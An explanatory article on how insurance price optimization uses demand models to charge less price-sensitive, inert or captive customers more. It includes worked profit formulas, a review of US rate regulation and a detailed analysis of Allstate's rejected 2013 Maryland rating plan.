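# How insurance price optimization charges captive and inert customers more

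## How insurers set prices and what an optimizer adds

Two drivers live on the same street, own the same model of car and have equally clean driving records. Their insurer expects to pay the same amount in claims for each over the coming year. At renewal, it raises the first driver's premium by 3% and the second's by 9%, because it predicts from its records that the first would leave over a larger increase and the second would stay. This can happen when an insurer uses price optimization, in which a computer chooses prices to maximize a business goal, such as profit or the share of customers who renew, using a model of how customers react to price.

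The figures are invented, but the pattern matches what Maryland's insurance regulator described in 2014. In a bulletin quoted in Insurance Journal's *Price Optimization and Insurance* (2026), the regulator wrote that a policyholder who seemed likely to switch would pay less than one who seemed likely to stay. One pricing model included whether a policyholder had ever complained. A complaint suggested that the customer would not accept a price increase, so someone who had complained could pay less than an otherwise identical customer who had not.

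Airlines, hotels and cable companies have priced in similar ways for years. Insurance differs partly because many people cannot go without it. Most places require drivers to carry it, and mortgage lenders usually require it for homes. Most US states also tie its price to its cost by law.

### From expected claims to a premium

An insurer sells a policy before it knows what the policy will cost, so actuaries estimate that cost from the past claims of many similar customers. They then calculate a cost-based rate, which covers the expected claims, the expense of handling claims, deciding whom to insure and selling policies, and a reasonable profit. The rate also accounts for what the insurer earns by investing premiums until claims fall due.

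An insurer calculates each customer's premium from a rating plan, which it usually files with a regulator. The plan starts with a base rate and multiplies it by rating factors, which are numbers assigned to characteristics such as the driver's age, the territory, and the make and year of the car. If the base rate is $800 and the factors are 1.10 for the territory, 0.95 for the driver's age and 1.20 for the car, the premium is $1,003. Insurers price home policies the same way, using characteristics such as the type of construction and the age of the roof.

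Suppose that claims in this territory have become more expensive, and the actuary's analysis supports a factor of 1.30 instead of 1.10. This indicated factor gives an indicated premium of $1,186. The insurer may still choose a lower factor for now. If it picks 1.20, the selected premium is $1,094. It might do this because it doubts the indication, since the territory is small and a few bad crashes can distort its record, or because it fears that customers will leave.

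Those two reasons involve different kinds of judgment. An actuary who doubts thin data is judging what the cost really is, which actuaries do throughout their work. Fear of losing customers instead affects how far the premium departs from the cost once the actuary has estimated it. Price optimization operates on this last step, between the indicated and the selected premium.

### What changed when insurers modeled demand

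Insurers considered how customers would react to prices long before they had software to help. In its *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015), the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the coordinating body for US state regulators, wrote that insurers had often asked how close they could come to the indicated premium without driving policyholders away. The answers were largely subjective, and insurers applied them broadly, for example to an entire rating territory. If a manager held back an increase in one city, the decision affected all policyholders there alike, even if the manager had misjudged them.

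A demand model replaces guesswork with an estimate of the chance that a given kind of customer will renew or buy at a given price. Analysts build it from recent records of customers, the prices they were offered and whether they accepted. If a 10% price increase drives away 2 in 100 customers from one group and 15 in 100 from another, the first group has the lower price elasticity. Software can then predict the renewals and profit from many different sets of prices and pick the set that best meets the insurer's goal.

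In *Insurance Pricing Optimization via Off-Policy Evaluation*, Günther, Semenovich and Wüthrich (2026) describe estimating demand and then choosing the most profitable price as a widely used approach to pricing across industries. Traditional insurance pricing, they write, instead aims to cover expected costs and does not explicitly model what customers are willing to pay. The idea of using demand estimates is not new to actuaries. The paper reviews earlier work, including a 2004 article that set out a procedure for using such estimates to maximize insurance revenue.

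Pricing also became more precise. The NAIC found that insurers had begun to select prices "at a very detailed or granular level", sometimes using personal data from outside insurance, and that they might eventually adjust prices for individual customers. Insurers could now measure how each departure from a cost-based price would affect their profit or retention.

Towers Watson, a consulting firm that sold optimization software, called elasticity of demand "a key ingredient" of the process. It also said that its demand models did not describe which customers shop around, only how likely a customer was to renew or accept a quote. This distinction makes little difference to the person paying the premium. People who seldom shop around tend to renew after an increase, so a model fitted to renewals can reflect that habit without including a variable for shopping.

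The insurer supplies the objective (the quantity to maximize or minimize) and the constraints (the limits on the answer). *CFA Response to Earnix March17 Presentation*, from the consumer group Consumer Federation of America, quotes a 2013 example from Earnix, another software vendor: "maximizing profitability while achieving X% of policy growth". Here profit is the objective and growth is the constraint, with no mention of loyal customers or people who do not shop around.

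### Three types of optimization

Towers Watson distinguished three main types, and they differ in where demand enters the price.

Ratebook optimization adjusts the factors in an existing rating plan. If costs support a factor of 1.20 for a suburb whose drivers rarely switch insurers, the software might propose 1.26, which would apply to every driver there. The Casualty Actuarial Society, the US professional body for actuaries who work on car, home and similar insurance, has argued that this method cannot charge different premiums to customers with the same risk profile. This is true largely by definition, because the NAIC defines a risk profile as the set of characteristics that the rating plan uses, so two customers with the same profile get the same factors. Drivers in the suburb can still pay a larger markup over their expected cost than drivers elsewhere.

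Individual price optimization sets a separate price for each policy based on its cost and the customer's predicted demand. Two neighbors might receive quotes of $1,000 and $1,070 even if they match on every characteristic in the rating plan. In 2015, the NAIC understood this practice to be more common in US retail and in insurance abroad than in US insurance.

Hybrid optimization leaves the cost-based calculation unchanged and multiplies the result by a factor derived from the demand model. For example, a $1,000 premium might be multiplied by 1.05 for customers the insurer expects to keep. This factor may or may not be related to expected costs.

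An optimizer can be constrained or unconstrained. Suppose a customer now pays $900 and has an indicated premium of $1,000. A constrained optimizer might have to choose a price between those two figures, while an unconstrained one could charge $1,150 if the model predicted that the customer would stay. The constraint prevents a price above the indicated premium, but prices within the range can still depend on how likely each customer is to leave. If two customers both have these figures, the one likely to leave might get a renewal price of $920 and the other the full $1,000.

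### The legal standard

In the United States, insurance is regulated mainly by the states, and almost all of them require that rates for personal insurance not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Broadly, an excessive rate overcharges customers, and an inadequate one brings in too little to pay the claims. The NAIC noted two exceptions in 2015. Illinois applied the rule only to workers' compensation and medical liability insurance, and Kentucky applied it only where the market was not competitive.

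"Unfairly discriminatory" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. Under two of the NAIC's model laws, which are templates that states may adopt, unfair discrimination exists when, after allowing for practical limitations, "price differentials fail to reflect equitably the differences in ...". An insurer may charge a 19-year-old far more than a 45-year-old if 19-year-olds cost far more to insure, but a price difference without a matching cost difference can be unfairly discriminatory.

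The definition also covers expenses, however, and as Insurance Journal points out, two customers with the same risk of loss can cost an insurer very different amounts to serve. This does little to justify charging customers more for staying, since a customer who stays, if anything, saves the insurer the expense of finding a replacement.

The Casualty Actuarial Society's 1988 statement of ratemaking principles also defines a rate as an estimate of the expected value of future costs. The society's board voted to rescind the statement in December 2020 and reinstated it the following year, according to Insurance Journal's *They’re Back! Actuarial Society, Under Pressure, Reinstates Ratemaking Rules* (2021).

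Still, the legal standard leaves some room because an indicated rate is only an estimate. Regulators have always accepted some difference between indicated and selected rates, though how much they accept, and for what reasons, varies by state.

### Capping and transition rules

One common and uncontroversial cause of such a gap is a revision to the insurer's rating plan, in which many small changes can compound into a large one. If six factors each rise by 5%, a $1,000 premium becomes $1,340, although nothing about the customer has changed. The same can happen when two insurers merge and move their customers onto a single plan.

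A capping rule spreads a large increase over several renewals. With a 15% limit on any one increase, this customer would pay $1,150 at the first renewal, about $1,323 at the second and the full $1,340 at the third. Transition rules do the same when an insurer overhauls a plan or combines two of them. Caps can also slow decreases, so a customer due a lower price has to wait for it.

While a cap is in effect, a new customer and a renewing customer with the same risk profile can pay different premiums. The NAIC accepted this as a temporary deviation and agreed that capping can serve the public. The usual cap applies the same limit to everyone and lasts only until each customer reaches the approved price.

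But an insurer can also build a demand model into a transition rule. The NAIC listed the "rate of transition" from the current premium to the proposed one among the things a hybrid factor can draw from a demand model. If the insurer sets this speed by predicted retention, customers who might leave could get their decreases faster than those expected to stay, even though both groups are nominally moving toward the same cost-based price. A regulator has to know why the speeds differ to distinguish this from ordinary capping.

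### How many insurers do this

The best-known figures on insurers' use of price optimization come from a 2013 survey by Earnix. According to the NAIC, the survey covered 73 major insurers, 55% of which considered customers' price elasticity. Among insurers with more than $1 billion in premiums, 45% used some form of price optimization. Of all the companies surveyed, 29% planned to start using it.

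In its announcement, *Insurance Companies are Increasingly Using Advanced Analytics to Better Understand Customers*, Earnix described the respondents as 73 executives and pricing professionals at companies selling car insurance in the United States and Canada, so some may have worked for the same insurer. It also said that 74% of large insurers optimized prices or planned to do so soon. Since 45 and 29 add up to 74, the 29% probably refers to large insurers as well. Earnix was selling price optimization software, so it had an interest in showing that the practice was spreading.

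State regulators had seen few filings that mentioned price optimization. The NAIC suggested that insurers might not be disclosing it clearly, or might be using it in ways that were not directly part of the filed rating plan.

In a later official survey of 194 home insurers, conducted in 2022–23, 68 companies reported using advanced machine-learning models in rating (Gaffney, 2023, *2022-23 Home Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis*). Most of these uses were for determining rating classes, retention modeling or other rate-related functions. The summary gives no separate count for retention modeling, and the survey left out generalized linear models, an older statistical technique that insurers use widely and that can also predict renewals. The number of companies optimizing prices could therefore be higher or lower than 68.

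As of December 2026, it is disputed whether insurers in the United States use price optimization. West Virginia's insurance commissioner, Erin Hunter, wrote in an October bulletin that some insurers "may be using" it there. *Is Price Optimization Raising its Head Again?* (Rabb, 2026) reported that Hunter's office would not explain what had prompted the warning. A spokesman for the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, told Rabb that no US property and casualty insurer engages in "this discriminatory practice", and State Farm denied using price optimization. The scope of such denials depends on how price optimization is defined, and the NAIC found no single accepted definition in 2015. An insurer that adjusts its ratebook with a demand model might not consider that a discriminatory practice of this kind.

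### Inert and captive customers

Such a system charges more to inert customers, who could switch insurer but seldom do, and to captive customers, who have no practical alternative. A customer may be captive because other companies have stopped selling home insurance in the area or will not accept the customer's driving record. The Consumer Federation of America makes a similar distinction in *CFA Urges States to Follow Texas's Lead and Ban Price Optimization* between loyal customers and people who lack the time, choices or means to shop around effectively.

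Inertia is common even when prices are rising fast. In *Price shocks, digital shifts put insurers' loyalty playbook to the test*, Recamara cites figures from the research firm J.D. Power showing that a record 57% of US car insurance customers shopped for a policy in 2025 and about 29% switched. The other 43% did not shop. Customers who shopped but stayed are harder to classify, since some already had the best price and others may have found that no other insurer would cover them.

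Researchers who study renewals describe a "let sleeping dogs lie" effect, in which customers tend to renew if nothing disturbs them but may start shopping around after a noticeable change. *Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets* (2021) used records of past car insurance renewals to work out which offers would be most profitable over several years. The version of the method that modeled this effect more flexibly appeared substantially more profitable.

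Captive and inert customers need different remedies. A reminder to compare prices may help someone who has never got around to it, but not someone whom no other company will insure. Yet the two look alike in the renewal records, because both received a higher price and stayed. A demand model fitted to those records will therefore assign both a low elasticity.

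## Why a profit objective charges inert customers more

The step from a low elasticity to a higher premium takes a few lines of calculus. Suppose an insurer offers a renewal at price p to a customer whose policy costs it c. It earns p − c if the customer renews and nothing otherwise. If r(p) is the chance that the customer renews at that price, the insurer's expected profit is

(p − c) × r(p).

A higher price increases the insurer's margin, p − c, but makes the customer less likely to renew. The most profitable price balances these two effects, and the insurer needs a curve relating price to the chance of renewal to find it.

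Actuaries often use a logistic curve to model how the chance of renewal depends on price. *Some Mathematical Aspects of Price Optimisation*, by Hashorva, Ratovomirija and colleagues, uses it for renewal pricing and gives each policyholder a separate price sensitivity. The S-shaped curve is nearly flat at prices where almost everyone renews or almost everyone leaves, and steepest where half would renew. If r is a customer's chance of renewal and b is their sensitivity per dollar, a $1 increase lowers r by about b × r × (1 − r). With b = 0.05 and r = 0.8, that is 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points.

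The extra dollar brings in r on average, because the insurer collects it only from customers who renew. It costs (p − c) × b × r × (1 − r), which is the margin on the customers it drives away. At the best price the gain equals the loss. Dividing both by r and rearranging gives

p − c = 1 / (b(1 − r)).

Because b is in the denominator of this formula, the lower a customer's sensitivity, the higher the markup. The formula doesn't include loyalty, age, income or years with the insurer. A price increase costs the insurer only the profit it loses when customers leave, so if few leave, the increase raises profit, whatever reasons the others have for staying.

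A customer who is very likely to renew has a small 1 − r, which also raises the markup. Because r falls as p rises, the insurer has to find the price at which the two sides of the formula are equal. For a single type of customer, there is only one such price.

### A worked example

The following figures are invented. Every customer costs the insurer $800. Shoppers have a price sensitivity of b = 0.05, and 80% of them renew at $900. Inert customers have b = 0.04, and 90% of them renew at $1,050.

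Those are also the most profitable prices for the two groups. The formula gives a markup of 1 / (0.05 × 0.2) = $100 for shoppers and 1 / (0.04 × 0.1) = $250 for inert customers. Inert customers are only a fifth less sensitive to price, but their markup is two and a half times as large because so many of them stay even at the higher price.

The insurer would not charge everyone $900, because it can make more profit by charging inert customers a higher price. Suppose each group has 100 customers who are offered that price. Raising the shoppers' price by $1 brings in $80 more from those who renew, but it also loses 0.8 of a customer worth $100, which is $80, so profit does not rise. Nearly all the inert customers renew at $900, so the same increase brings in about $100 more from them and loses only about 11 cents. Further increases raise profit until the price reaches $1,050, where an extra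 dollar brings in $90 from those who renew and loses $90 from those who leave.

Now suppose there are two shoppers for every inert customer. With separate prices, the insurer expects to earn $80 from each shopper and $225 from each inert customer, or $385 from the three. If it must charge everyone the same price, the most profitable price is about $912, and its expected profit falls to about $266. The inert customer saves $138, while shoppers pay $12 more and 69% of them renew instead of 80%.

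However, an equal-price rule does not always help inert customers. If there are as many shoppers as inert customers, the most profitable single price is about $1,050. Nearly all the shoppers leave at that price, but the insurer makes about $226 from each pair of customers, compared with about $192 at the most profitable price that keeps many of the shoppers. Inert customers pay as much as before, and shoppers lose the $900 offer. The lower price becomes more profitable when there are more than roughly three shoppers for every two inert customers.

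The example exaggerates the sums involved and leaves out competitors' reactions. In *Optimal Illusion*, Miller and Moulder (2024) simulated a more varied portfolio of 100,000 customers, about 80% of whom would renew at unchanged prices. They limited each price change to 20% up or down and held the total expected cost of the renewed policies at $68 million. Changing all prices by the same percentage produced a profit of $11.96 million, and optimization raised this by 19%, to $14.25 million. The larger increases tended to go to customers who were less sensitive to price and to those already likely to renew. A uniform increase of about 3% would have produced a similar profit with about 2% less business, so an insurer did not need to know each customer's price sensitivity to earn the extra money.

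### Removing elasticity but keeping tenure

Suppose the insurer in the example, with two shoppers per inert customer, is no longer allowed to use individual estimates of elasticity but can still set one price for long-standing customers and another for newer ones. Long-standing customers make up a third of the total, and 80% of them are inert, compared with 10% of newer customers.

The most profitable prices are now about $1,050 for long-standing customers and $903 for newer ones. Tenure has become a proxy, a permitted variable that carries information about a forbidden one. The proxy is imperfect, because one inert customer in five is newer and gets the lower price, while one shopper in ten is long-standing, gets the higher price and almost certainly leaves. Even so, the insurer offers inert customers an average price about $103 higher than it offers shoppers, compared with $150 higher when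 it could use elasticity directly.

| Pricing rule | Average offer to shoppers | Average offer to inert customers | Expected profit per three customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices by elasticity | $900 | $1,050 | $385 |
| One price for everyone | $912 | $912 | $266 |
| Separate prices by tenure | $917 | $1,020 | $344 |

The tenure bands recover about two-thirds of the profit that the insurer would lose under a single price. An analyst who gives the software a profit objective and a list of permitted variables will get these two prices even if nobody intends them, because tenure is the only remaining variable that predicts who will stay.

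A general estimate of how likely each customer is to renew can serve the same purpose. Miller and Moulder attribute about 28% of the potential gains in their main simulation to differences in customers' initial chance of renewal, and the rest to differences in sensitivity. When they replaced the sensitivity estimates with pure noise, the insurer still kept half of the gains in a version where customers differed little in sensitivity but widely in their chance of renewal. Under those conditions, an insurer that removed elasticity from its model would still get much of the same effect.

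### Retention targets

Insurers rarely maximize one year's profit without constraints. Hashorva and colleagues describe several, including a minimum share of customers who must renew and a range for each price change. They tested these two on 1,000 simulated policyholders, maximizing premium income rather than profit and limiting price changes to between −10% and +20%. When the software had to keep at least 75% of customers, it raised every premium by the full 20%. With a minimum of 85%, it raised 703 premiums and cut 297, and the expected number of policies hardly changed.

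A target for average retention gives the insurer a reason to keep customers, but it does not specifically protect loyal ones, because it does not determine who gets the lower prices. Mathematically, the target works like a fixed bonus for every renewal, which lowers the insurer's best price for each customer. In the invented example, about 83% of customers renew at the two separate prices. To raise that to 88%, the insurer would cut the shoppers' price by about $8, to $892, and the inert customers' price by only about $5, to $1,045. The gap widens slightly because a price cut wins more renewals among shoppers, who are more likely to leave.

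### Cheap first years

If the insurer plans over several years, a customer who buys or renews today also brings a chance of future profit. Call the expected value of that profit V. The insurer now maximizes (p − c + V) × r(p), and the best markup becomes

p − c = 1 / (b(1 − r)) − V.

The more a customer is likely to be worth later (V), the less the insurer charges now. If V is large enough, the first price can be below cost.

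To extend the invented example, suppose new customers compare quotes carefully, with b = 0.05, and one in five accepts a quote of $825. If the insurer cares only about this year, $825 is its best price. Now suppose everyone who buys becomes inert and faces a renewal price of $1,050 next year, which gives the insurer an expected profit of $225 on the renewal. If the insurer counts that profit, its best first-year price falls to about $756, $44 below cost, and 89% of the people quoted accept. The customer's premium then rises by $294 at the first renewal, although the risk has not changed. Raising the premium over several renewals instead is called price walking, which Britain banned in home and motor insurance from 2022.

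Emms (2006), in *Pricing General Insurance with Constraints*, studied an insurer that sets premiums to maximize its wealth at the end of a planning period, after allowing for outstanding claims. For some inputs, the best strategy was to start with low premiums, build up a large customer base and raise premiums later. Without constraints, the best initial premium could be negative. The insurer in this model charges old and new customers the same price at any given time, so the model does not describe price walking as such. But it shows that the objective alone can lead an insurer to set low prices and then raise them, even without data on individual customers.

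The timing of price increases depends on how the insurer sets up the problem. *Customer Price Sensitivities in Competitive Automobile Insurance Markets* calculated offers over three renewals for 10,073 customers of a large Dutch insurer. The increases were slightly smaller at first and larger later, because an early increase would make the policy less competitive in the following years. But in a three-year simulation by Miller and Moulder that required a certain volume of business in the final year, the best strategy was to raise prices a little more at the start and ease them later to meet the target.

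Optimization also changes which customers remain, because price-sensitive customers get better offers and stay, while increases gradually drive away some of the others. When Miller and Moulder simulated keeping one set of optimized prices for five years, the 19% profit advantage over uniform pricing shrank to 10%. Their simulation did not include new customers, who in practice would replace some of the inert ones.

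Competition may return part of the profit to customers. Thomas, in *Non-Risk Price Discrimination in Insurance*, analyzes "inertia pricing", in which renewing customers pay more than new customers with the same risk. The analysis suggests that this intensifies competition, so the industry earns less and customers as a whole pay less. But not every customer gains. In the extended example, customers who stay would subsidize a person who switches every year and always pays $756.

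### How insurers estimate sensitivity

In practice, an analyst has to estimate each customer's price sensitivity, which we have so far treated as known. Analysts usually do this by fitting a logistic curve to past renewals and letting the effect of price differ between groups, for example by age or tenure.

Price sensitivity is hard to estimate because nobody can observe how the same customer would have responded to a different price. A driver who accepted a 12% increase might have left at 15%, or might have accepted 30%. The analyst has to infer the answer from other customers, but insurers do not assign price changes at random. Suppose an insurer gives its largest increases to drivers who have recently had accidents. These drivers may stay because other companies would charge them even more. Large increases would then coincide with few departures in the records, and the analyst could mistake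 a lack of alternatives for indifference to price.

Including the accident record in the model helps only if drivers with similar records received different price changes. Actuaries have therefore borrowed methods from research on medical treatments, with the price change as the treatment and whether the customer leaves as the outcome. The Dutch car insurance study sorted 71,522 renewals into five bands by the size of the price change. To estimate how a customer would have reacted to a different band, it used customers who had received a change in that band and had a similar estimated chance of receiving it. This works only if the records include everything that affected both the price change and the decision to leave, and if each kind of customer had some chance of receiving each price change.

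The study's estimates suggest that the insurer could have roughly doubled its profit while losing about 20% of its customers a year instead of 30%. The gain is probably overstated, because the same model both chose the new prices and predicted how customers would respond to them, a practice Miller and Moulder warn against. When the model underestimates a customer's risk of leaving, the optimizer tends to charge that customer more, so the same errors that influence the prices also inflate the predicted profit.

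Past optimization makes the problem worse, because an insurer that has always offered price cuts to its most sensitive customers has no record of how they respond to increases. Miller and Moulder showed this with simulated customers whose true average sensitivity was −3.00, on a scale where a more negative number means more people leave. A model fitted to random price changes recovered −3.00, but the same type of model fitted to previously optimized prices gave −1.84, so customers appeared much more tolerant of increases than they were. Optimizing with that estimate spread prices further apart but made no more profit than a uniform price change.

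They describe this as an extreme case, because the model used the same sensitivity for everyone. A more detailed model did well even with the optimized data. Still, if the estimate of b is too low, the pricing formula sets the markup too high, which benefits neither the customer nor the insurer.

The most reliable remedy is to vary some prices at random. Günther and colleagues propose an experimental phase in which the insurer knows the exact probability of every price it offers. The insurer can then evaluate a new pricing rule without a full demand model. It selects the customers who received the price the new rule would have given them, and weights each by the inverse of the probability of that offer. If one customer in five received a 10% increase at random, each selected customer who received it counts five times. The insurer can reuse the data to compare many rules, but the estimates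 can be very noisy if few customers received the relevant prices. Günther and colleagues propose reducing the noise by using information from nearby prices, and they tested this method on synthetic travel insurance data.

Random price tests are expensive, and they make some customers pay more by chance. In Miller and Moulder's simulations, an insurer needed at least 5,000 to 10,000 randomly priced renewals to estimate even simple differences between groups. Halving the size of the price changes roughly quadrupled the number of renewals needed. Small insurers may not have enough customers for this. Even a perfect experiment would not show which customers are inert and which are captive.

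### Objective, constraint or input

When an insurer uses software that sets a price of $900 for one customer and $1,050 for another with the same expected cost, the fault can be the software's objective, a missing constraint or an input that the insurer should not have used. Fixing one of these can leave the others unfixed.

An objective is wrong if achieving it perfectly would still give an unacceptable result. Miller and Moulder give an example unrelated to loyalty. When they maximized profit while holding the number of customers fixed, the software cut prices on small policies, where each renewal was cheap to win, and raised them on large ones. Profit was 14% higher than under a target based on expected claims costs that kept a similar number of customers, but the insurer was driving away its largest policies. The software had met a target that poorly described what an insurer would want.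 Similarly, if premiums are supposed to reflect costs, maximizing profit from each customer is the wrong objective. A more accurate demand model would not fix this, because it would let the insurer separate inert customers from shoppers more precisely.

Alternatively, one can accept profit as a legitimate goal and object to the lack of limits. The NAIC suggested that regulators could, among other constraints, require optimized rates to preserve cost-based differences. If this means that prices may differ only where costs do, everyone in the worked example has to pay the same, because each customer costs the insurer $800. That rule still allows a price of $1,050 for everyone when there are as many inert customers as shoppers. Preventing that requires a separate limit on the markup, much as US law treats excessive rates and unfairly discriminatory rates as separate problems.

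A limit on prices should also be an explicit constraint rather than a change to the assumptions about demand. Emms discusses a 1986 model by the actuary Greg Taylor, in which the best strategy could also involve selling at a loss. Taylor ruled this out by changing the assumptions about how customers respond to price. Emms objected that customers' demand should not depend on the insurer's preferences, and instead kept the demand curve and added a minimum premium. Similarly, an insurer could get more equal prices by modelling inert customers as if they were as sensitive to price as everyone else, but its renewal forecasts would then be wrong. With an explicit constraint on price differences, it can forecast accurately and still charge equal prices.

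The remaining option is to ban certain inputs. The NAIC also suggested limiting the variables that insurers can use to define a risk class, and gave a measure of retention as an example. Such a ban is easy to state, and a regulator can check a list of variables without solving the optimization problem. But as the tenure bands showed, if the insurer removes the elasticity estimate and then tenure, the software will still use any other variables that predict renewal. Some of those variables also predict claims. An insurer may need a driver's age, for example, to estimate the cost of a policy, and can also use it to decide how far above that cost to set the price.

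## Allstate's rejected Maryland rating plan

In 2013 Allstate, one of the largest car insurers in the United States, asked Maryland to approve new prices for about 93,000 drivers. According to its new model of each driver's likely cost, many existing premiums were far too high or too low. Allstate proposed to move each customer's premium only part of the way toward the price the model supported, and the size of the change depended on predictions of who would leave.

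Maryland rejected the plan, and it never took effect there. Allstate had already given the state each customer's old premium, cost-based premium and proposed premium. Outsiders later used these figures to work out who would have paid more under the plan.

### A personal factor for each customer

The filing listed each customer's current premium, the indicated premium from the new cost model, and the selected premium Allstate wanted to charge. Allstate calculated the selected premium by multiplying the old rating plan's result by one more factor, a final step it called Complementary Group Rating.

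Allstate calculated this factor by working backward from the selected premium. Suppose the old plan gives a premium of $1,000, including $50 of fixed expenses that the factor does not affect. To charge $1,045, Allstate needs a factor of about 1.047, which raises the other $950 to $995. Allstate allowed for 1,000 possible factors, from 0.1066 to 9.3823, but it used a much narrower range. In a similar Louisiana filing, the factors ran from 0.7759 to 1.4668.

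Allstate identified policies by "micro-segment" because technical constraints kept it from attaching a factor to a policy number. A micro-segment was a combination of the territory, the oldest driver's sex and exact date of birth, and the number of years with the previous insurer. Maryland's table of factors was 1,101 pages long.

The predictions came from two retention models. One estimated the chance that a customer would renew after receiving a renewal letter, and the other estimated the chance that a customer would leave during the policy period. According to the attachments to Allstate's *Loss Model Variable List*, the renewal model's inputs included the number of past renewals, the last three premium changes and the expected next change. Both models used the current premium as an input.

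Allstate (2016) explained how it chose the factors in a letter to Colorado's regulator. Each new premium had to fall between the customer's current premium and the indicated premium. The percentage change had to stay within set limits (20% up or down in Colorado). The total premium from all customers had to stay the same. Within these constraints, Allstate maximized the number of vehicles it expected to still insure at the end of the policy period.

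### Three groups of customers

The Markup, a nonprofit news organization, and Consumer Reports (2020) analyzed the Maryland figures. They had data on 92,792 policies and dropped 70 whose ZIP codes were not in their census data.

The analysis began with a linear regression, which finds the weights on the current and indicated premiums that best reproduce the selected premium. Each extra dollar of current premium was associated with 94 cents more in the selected premium, compared with 12 cents for each extra dollar of indicated premium. The proposed prices therefore mostly followed the old ones. The model accounted for 99.4% of the variation, but its errors showed a separate cluster of customers with increases above 9.5%, leaving three groups.

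| Proposed change | Policies | Share | Change due under the new cost model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease of up to 0.5%, or no change | 48,700 | 52.52% | Median decrease of $150.04 |
| Increase of up to about 5% | 42,191 | 45.50% | Median increase of 21.8% |
| Increase of 9.5% to 20% | 1,831 | 1.97% | Generally an increase of $381 or more |

The median decrease offered to the first group was $1.92. Allstate proposed a decrease of $5.83 for one customer who was paying $6,149.75 for six months of coverage and had an indicated premium of $1,795.52.

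To find out what separated the groups, The Markup and Consumer Reports used a decision tree, a program that learns to sort cases with a short series of yes-or-no questions. They built it on 80% of the policies and tested it on the rest. The questions could draw on the current premium, the gap between the current and indicated premiums, the oldest driver's age and sex, years with the previous insurer, and the income and racial makeup of the ZIP code. The tree put 99.69% of the 18,544 test policies in the right group, using at most three questions per policy.

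Most of that accuracy was easy to achieve. Allstate's rules already required premiums to move toward the indicated level, and large increases were so rare that predicting a small increase for every customer whose premium was due to rise would have been right about 98% of the time. The stronger evidence is that the tree correctly identified 356 of the 366 large increases in the test data and wrongly predicted only seven others.

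The limit on a customer's increase depended mainly on how much the customer already paid. Drivers who paid more than $1,883.97 for six months and were due an increase of at least $381 would have faced increases of up to 20%. The median customer paid $860.49. Others due an increase would have paid at most about 5% more. Another 200 customers met both conditions but would have received the smaller increase, and 128 of them paid within about $100 of the $1,883.97 threshold.

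Two 32-year-old men in Prince George's County show the difference. Both were due almost the same percentage increase.

| | Higher-paying driver | Lower-paying driver |
|---|---|---|
| Current premium | $2,617.42 | $814.48 |
| Increase due | 21.7%, about $568 | 21.8%, about $178 |
| Increase proposed | 20.0%, or $522.45 | 4.8%, or $39.17 |
| Selected premium | $3,139.87 | $853.65 |
| Part of the gap closed | 92% | 22% |

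The lower-paying driver meets neither condition, so this pair does not show which condition mattered. The Markup also compared two 42-year-old women in Baltimore County who were each due an increase of about $1,166. Allstate proposed to charge $706 more to the one paying $3,610.58 and only $86 more to the one paying $1,885.32. The second woman paid $1.35 more than the threshold, so she was one of the exceptions near it.

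Allstate estimated that the drivers facing large increases, whom The Markup called a "suckers list", would still have paid no more than their coverage was worth, apart from tiny rounding differences. The man paying $2,617.42 would have ended up about $46 below his indicated premium. The drivers due decreases, a larger group, would have kept paying more than their cost-based price. The Markup calculated that they would have missed out on more than $10.5 million in the first six months.

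### Age, sex and neighborhood

The Markup and Consumer Reports then compared the makeup of the three groups with that of all customers. They used a standard test for differences in proportions and the Marascuilo procedure, which compares several proportions with one another. They set the significance threshold at 0.0001, so chance alone would rarely produce a positive result.

Drivers aged 41 to 62 were overrepresented among the large increases, probably because they already had the highest median premiums. Policies whose oldest driver was a man were also overrepresented. Young men, who often pay more for car insurance, did not account for this result, since only 11 of the men in the group were under 25.

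Older customers would have lost mainly through the missing discounts. The data included 16,570 policies whose oldest driver was 63 or over, and 70.8% of these were due a decrease. The median decrease due was $163.79, and the median decrease offered was $1.64.

The filing did not record race, so The Markup and Consumer Reports used census figures for each ZIP code. Customers in ZIP codes that were at least 75% nonwhite were overrepresented among those facing the large increases, and customers in ZIP codes that were less than 25% nonwhite were underrepresented.

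These comparisons show who would have borne the increases. They do not hold the current premium constant, so they do not show that Allstate would have treated two people with the same current and indicated premiums differently because of age, sex or neighborhood. If one group already pays more, a rule based on current premiums can affect it more without using any information about the group.

### Did price sensitivity cause the pattern?

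Based on the results, Consumer Reports wrote that Allstate appeared to assume that drivers with cheap policies would shop around and those with expensive ones would not. That may be right, but the premiums alone do not prove that Allstate's models had identified high-paying customers as less sensitive to price.

The same pattern could arise if everyone reacted equally to a given percentage increase. Allstate's goal was to keep as many vehicles as possible under a revenue constraint measured in dollars, so the optimizer should put increases where each extra dollar drives away the fewest vehicles. The higher-paying man's premium was 3.2 times the other's, so the $522 increase that raised his premium by 20% would have raised the other man's by 64%. The increases would then fall on large policies, as in Miller and Moulder's simulation.

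The limits could also have shaped the results. No decrease exceeded half a percent, and no increase fell between about 5% and 9.5%. The premiums are consistent with Allstate choosing these cutoffs itself, or with its retention models predicting a jump in the number of customers leaving after increases above 5%.

Allstate's letters are better evidence that predicted customer reactions mattered. Louisiana's regulator asked whether the less price-sensitive of two similar customers would pay more. Allstate (2015) answered that if both were due an increase, "the less elastic customer may be selected to increase by more", though the new premium would have to fall between the current and indicated premiums.

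A table in the same letter shows a similar split in the changes Allstate proposed in Louisiana. Of the 10,930 policyholders due an increase of 20% to 25%, about 77% would have received less than 5%, and about 17% would have received 15% to 20%.

### Allstate's defense

Allstate told The Markup that the Maryland plan aimed to "minimize customer disruption and provide competitive prices". Disruption was a real concern because Allstate expected to overhaul its cost models every one to three years, whereas insurers used to do so every five to ten. Charging each new estimate in full could make premiums swing back and forth.

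The traditional remedy, adjusting each rating factor part of the way, can move a customer's premium in the wrong direction. In a hypothetical example that Allstate gave Colorado, a truck owner due an 8.4% increase got a decrease of about 2.4% because the factors moved by different amounts. Complementary Group Rating avoids this by keeping each customer's premium between the current and indicated amounts. Hunter (2016), in *CFA's Hunter Reacts in Actuarial Battle*, replied that such reversals were rare and would not occur if insurers did not cap increases.

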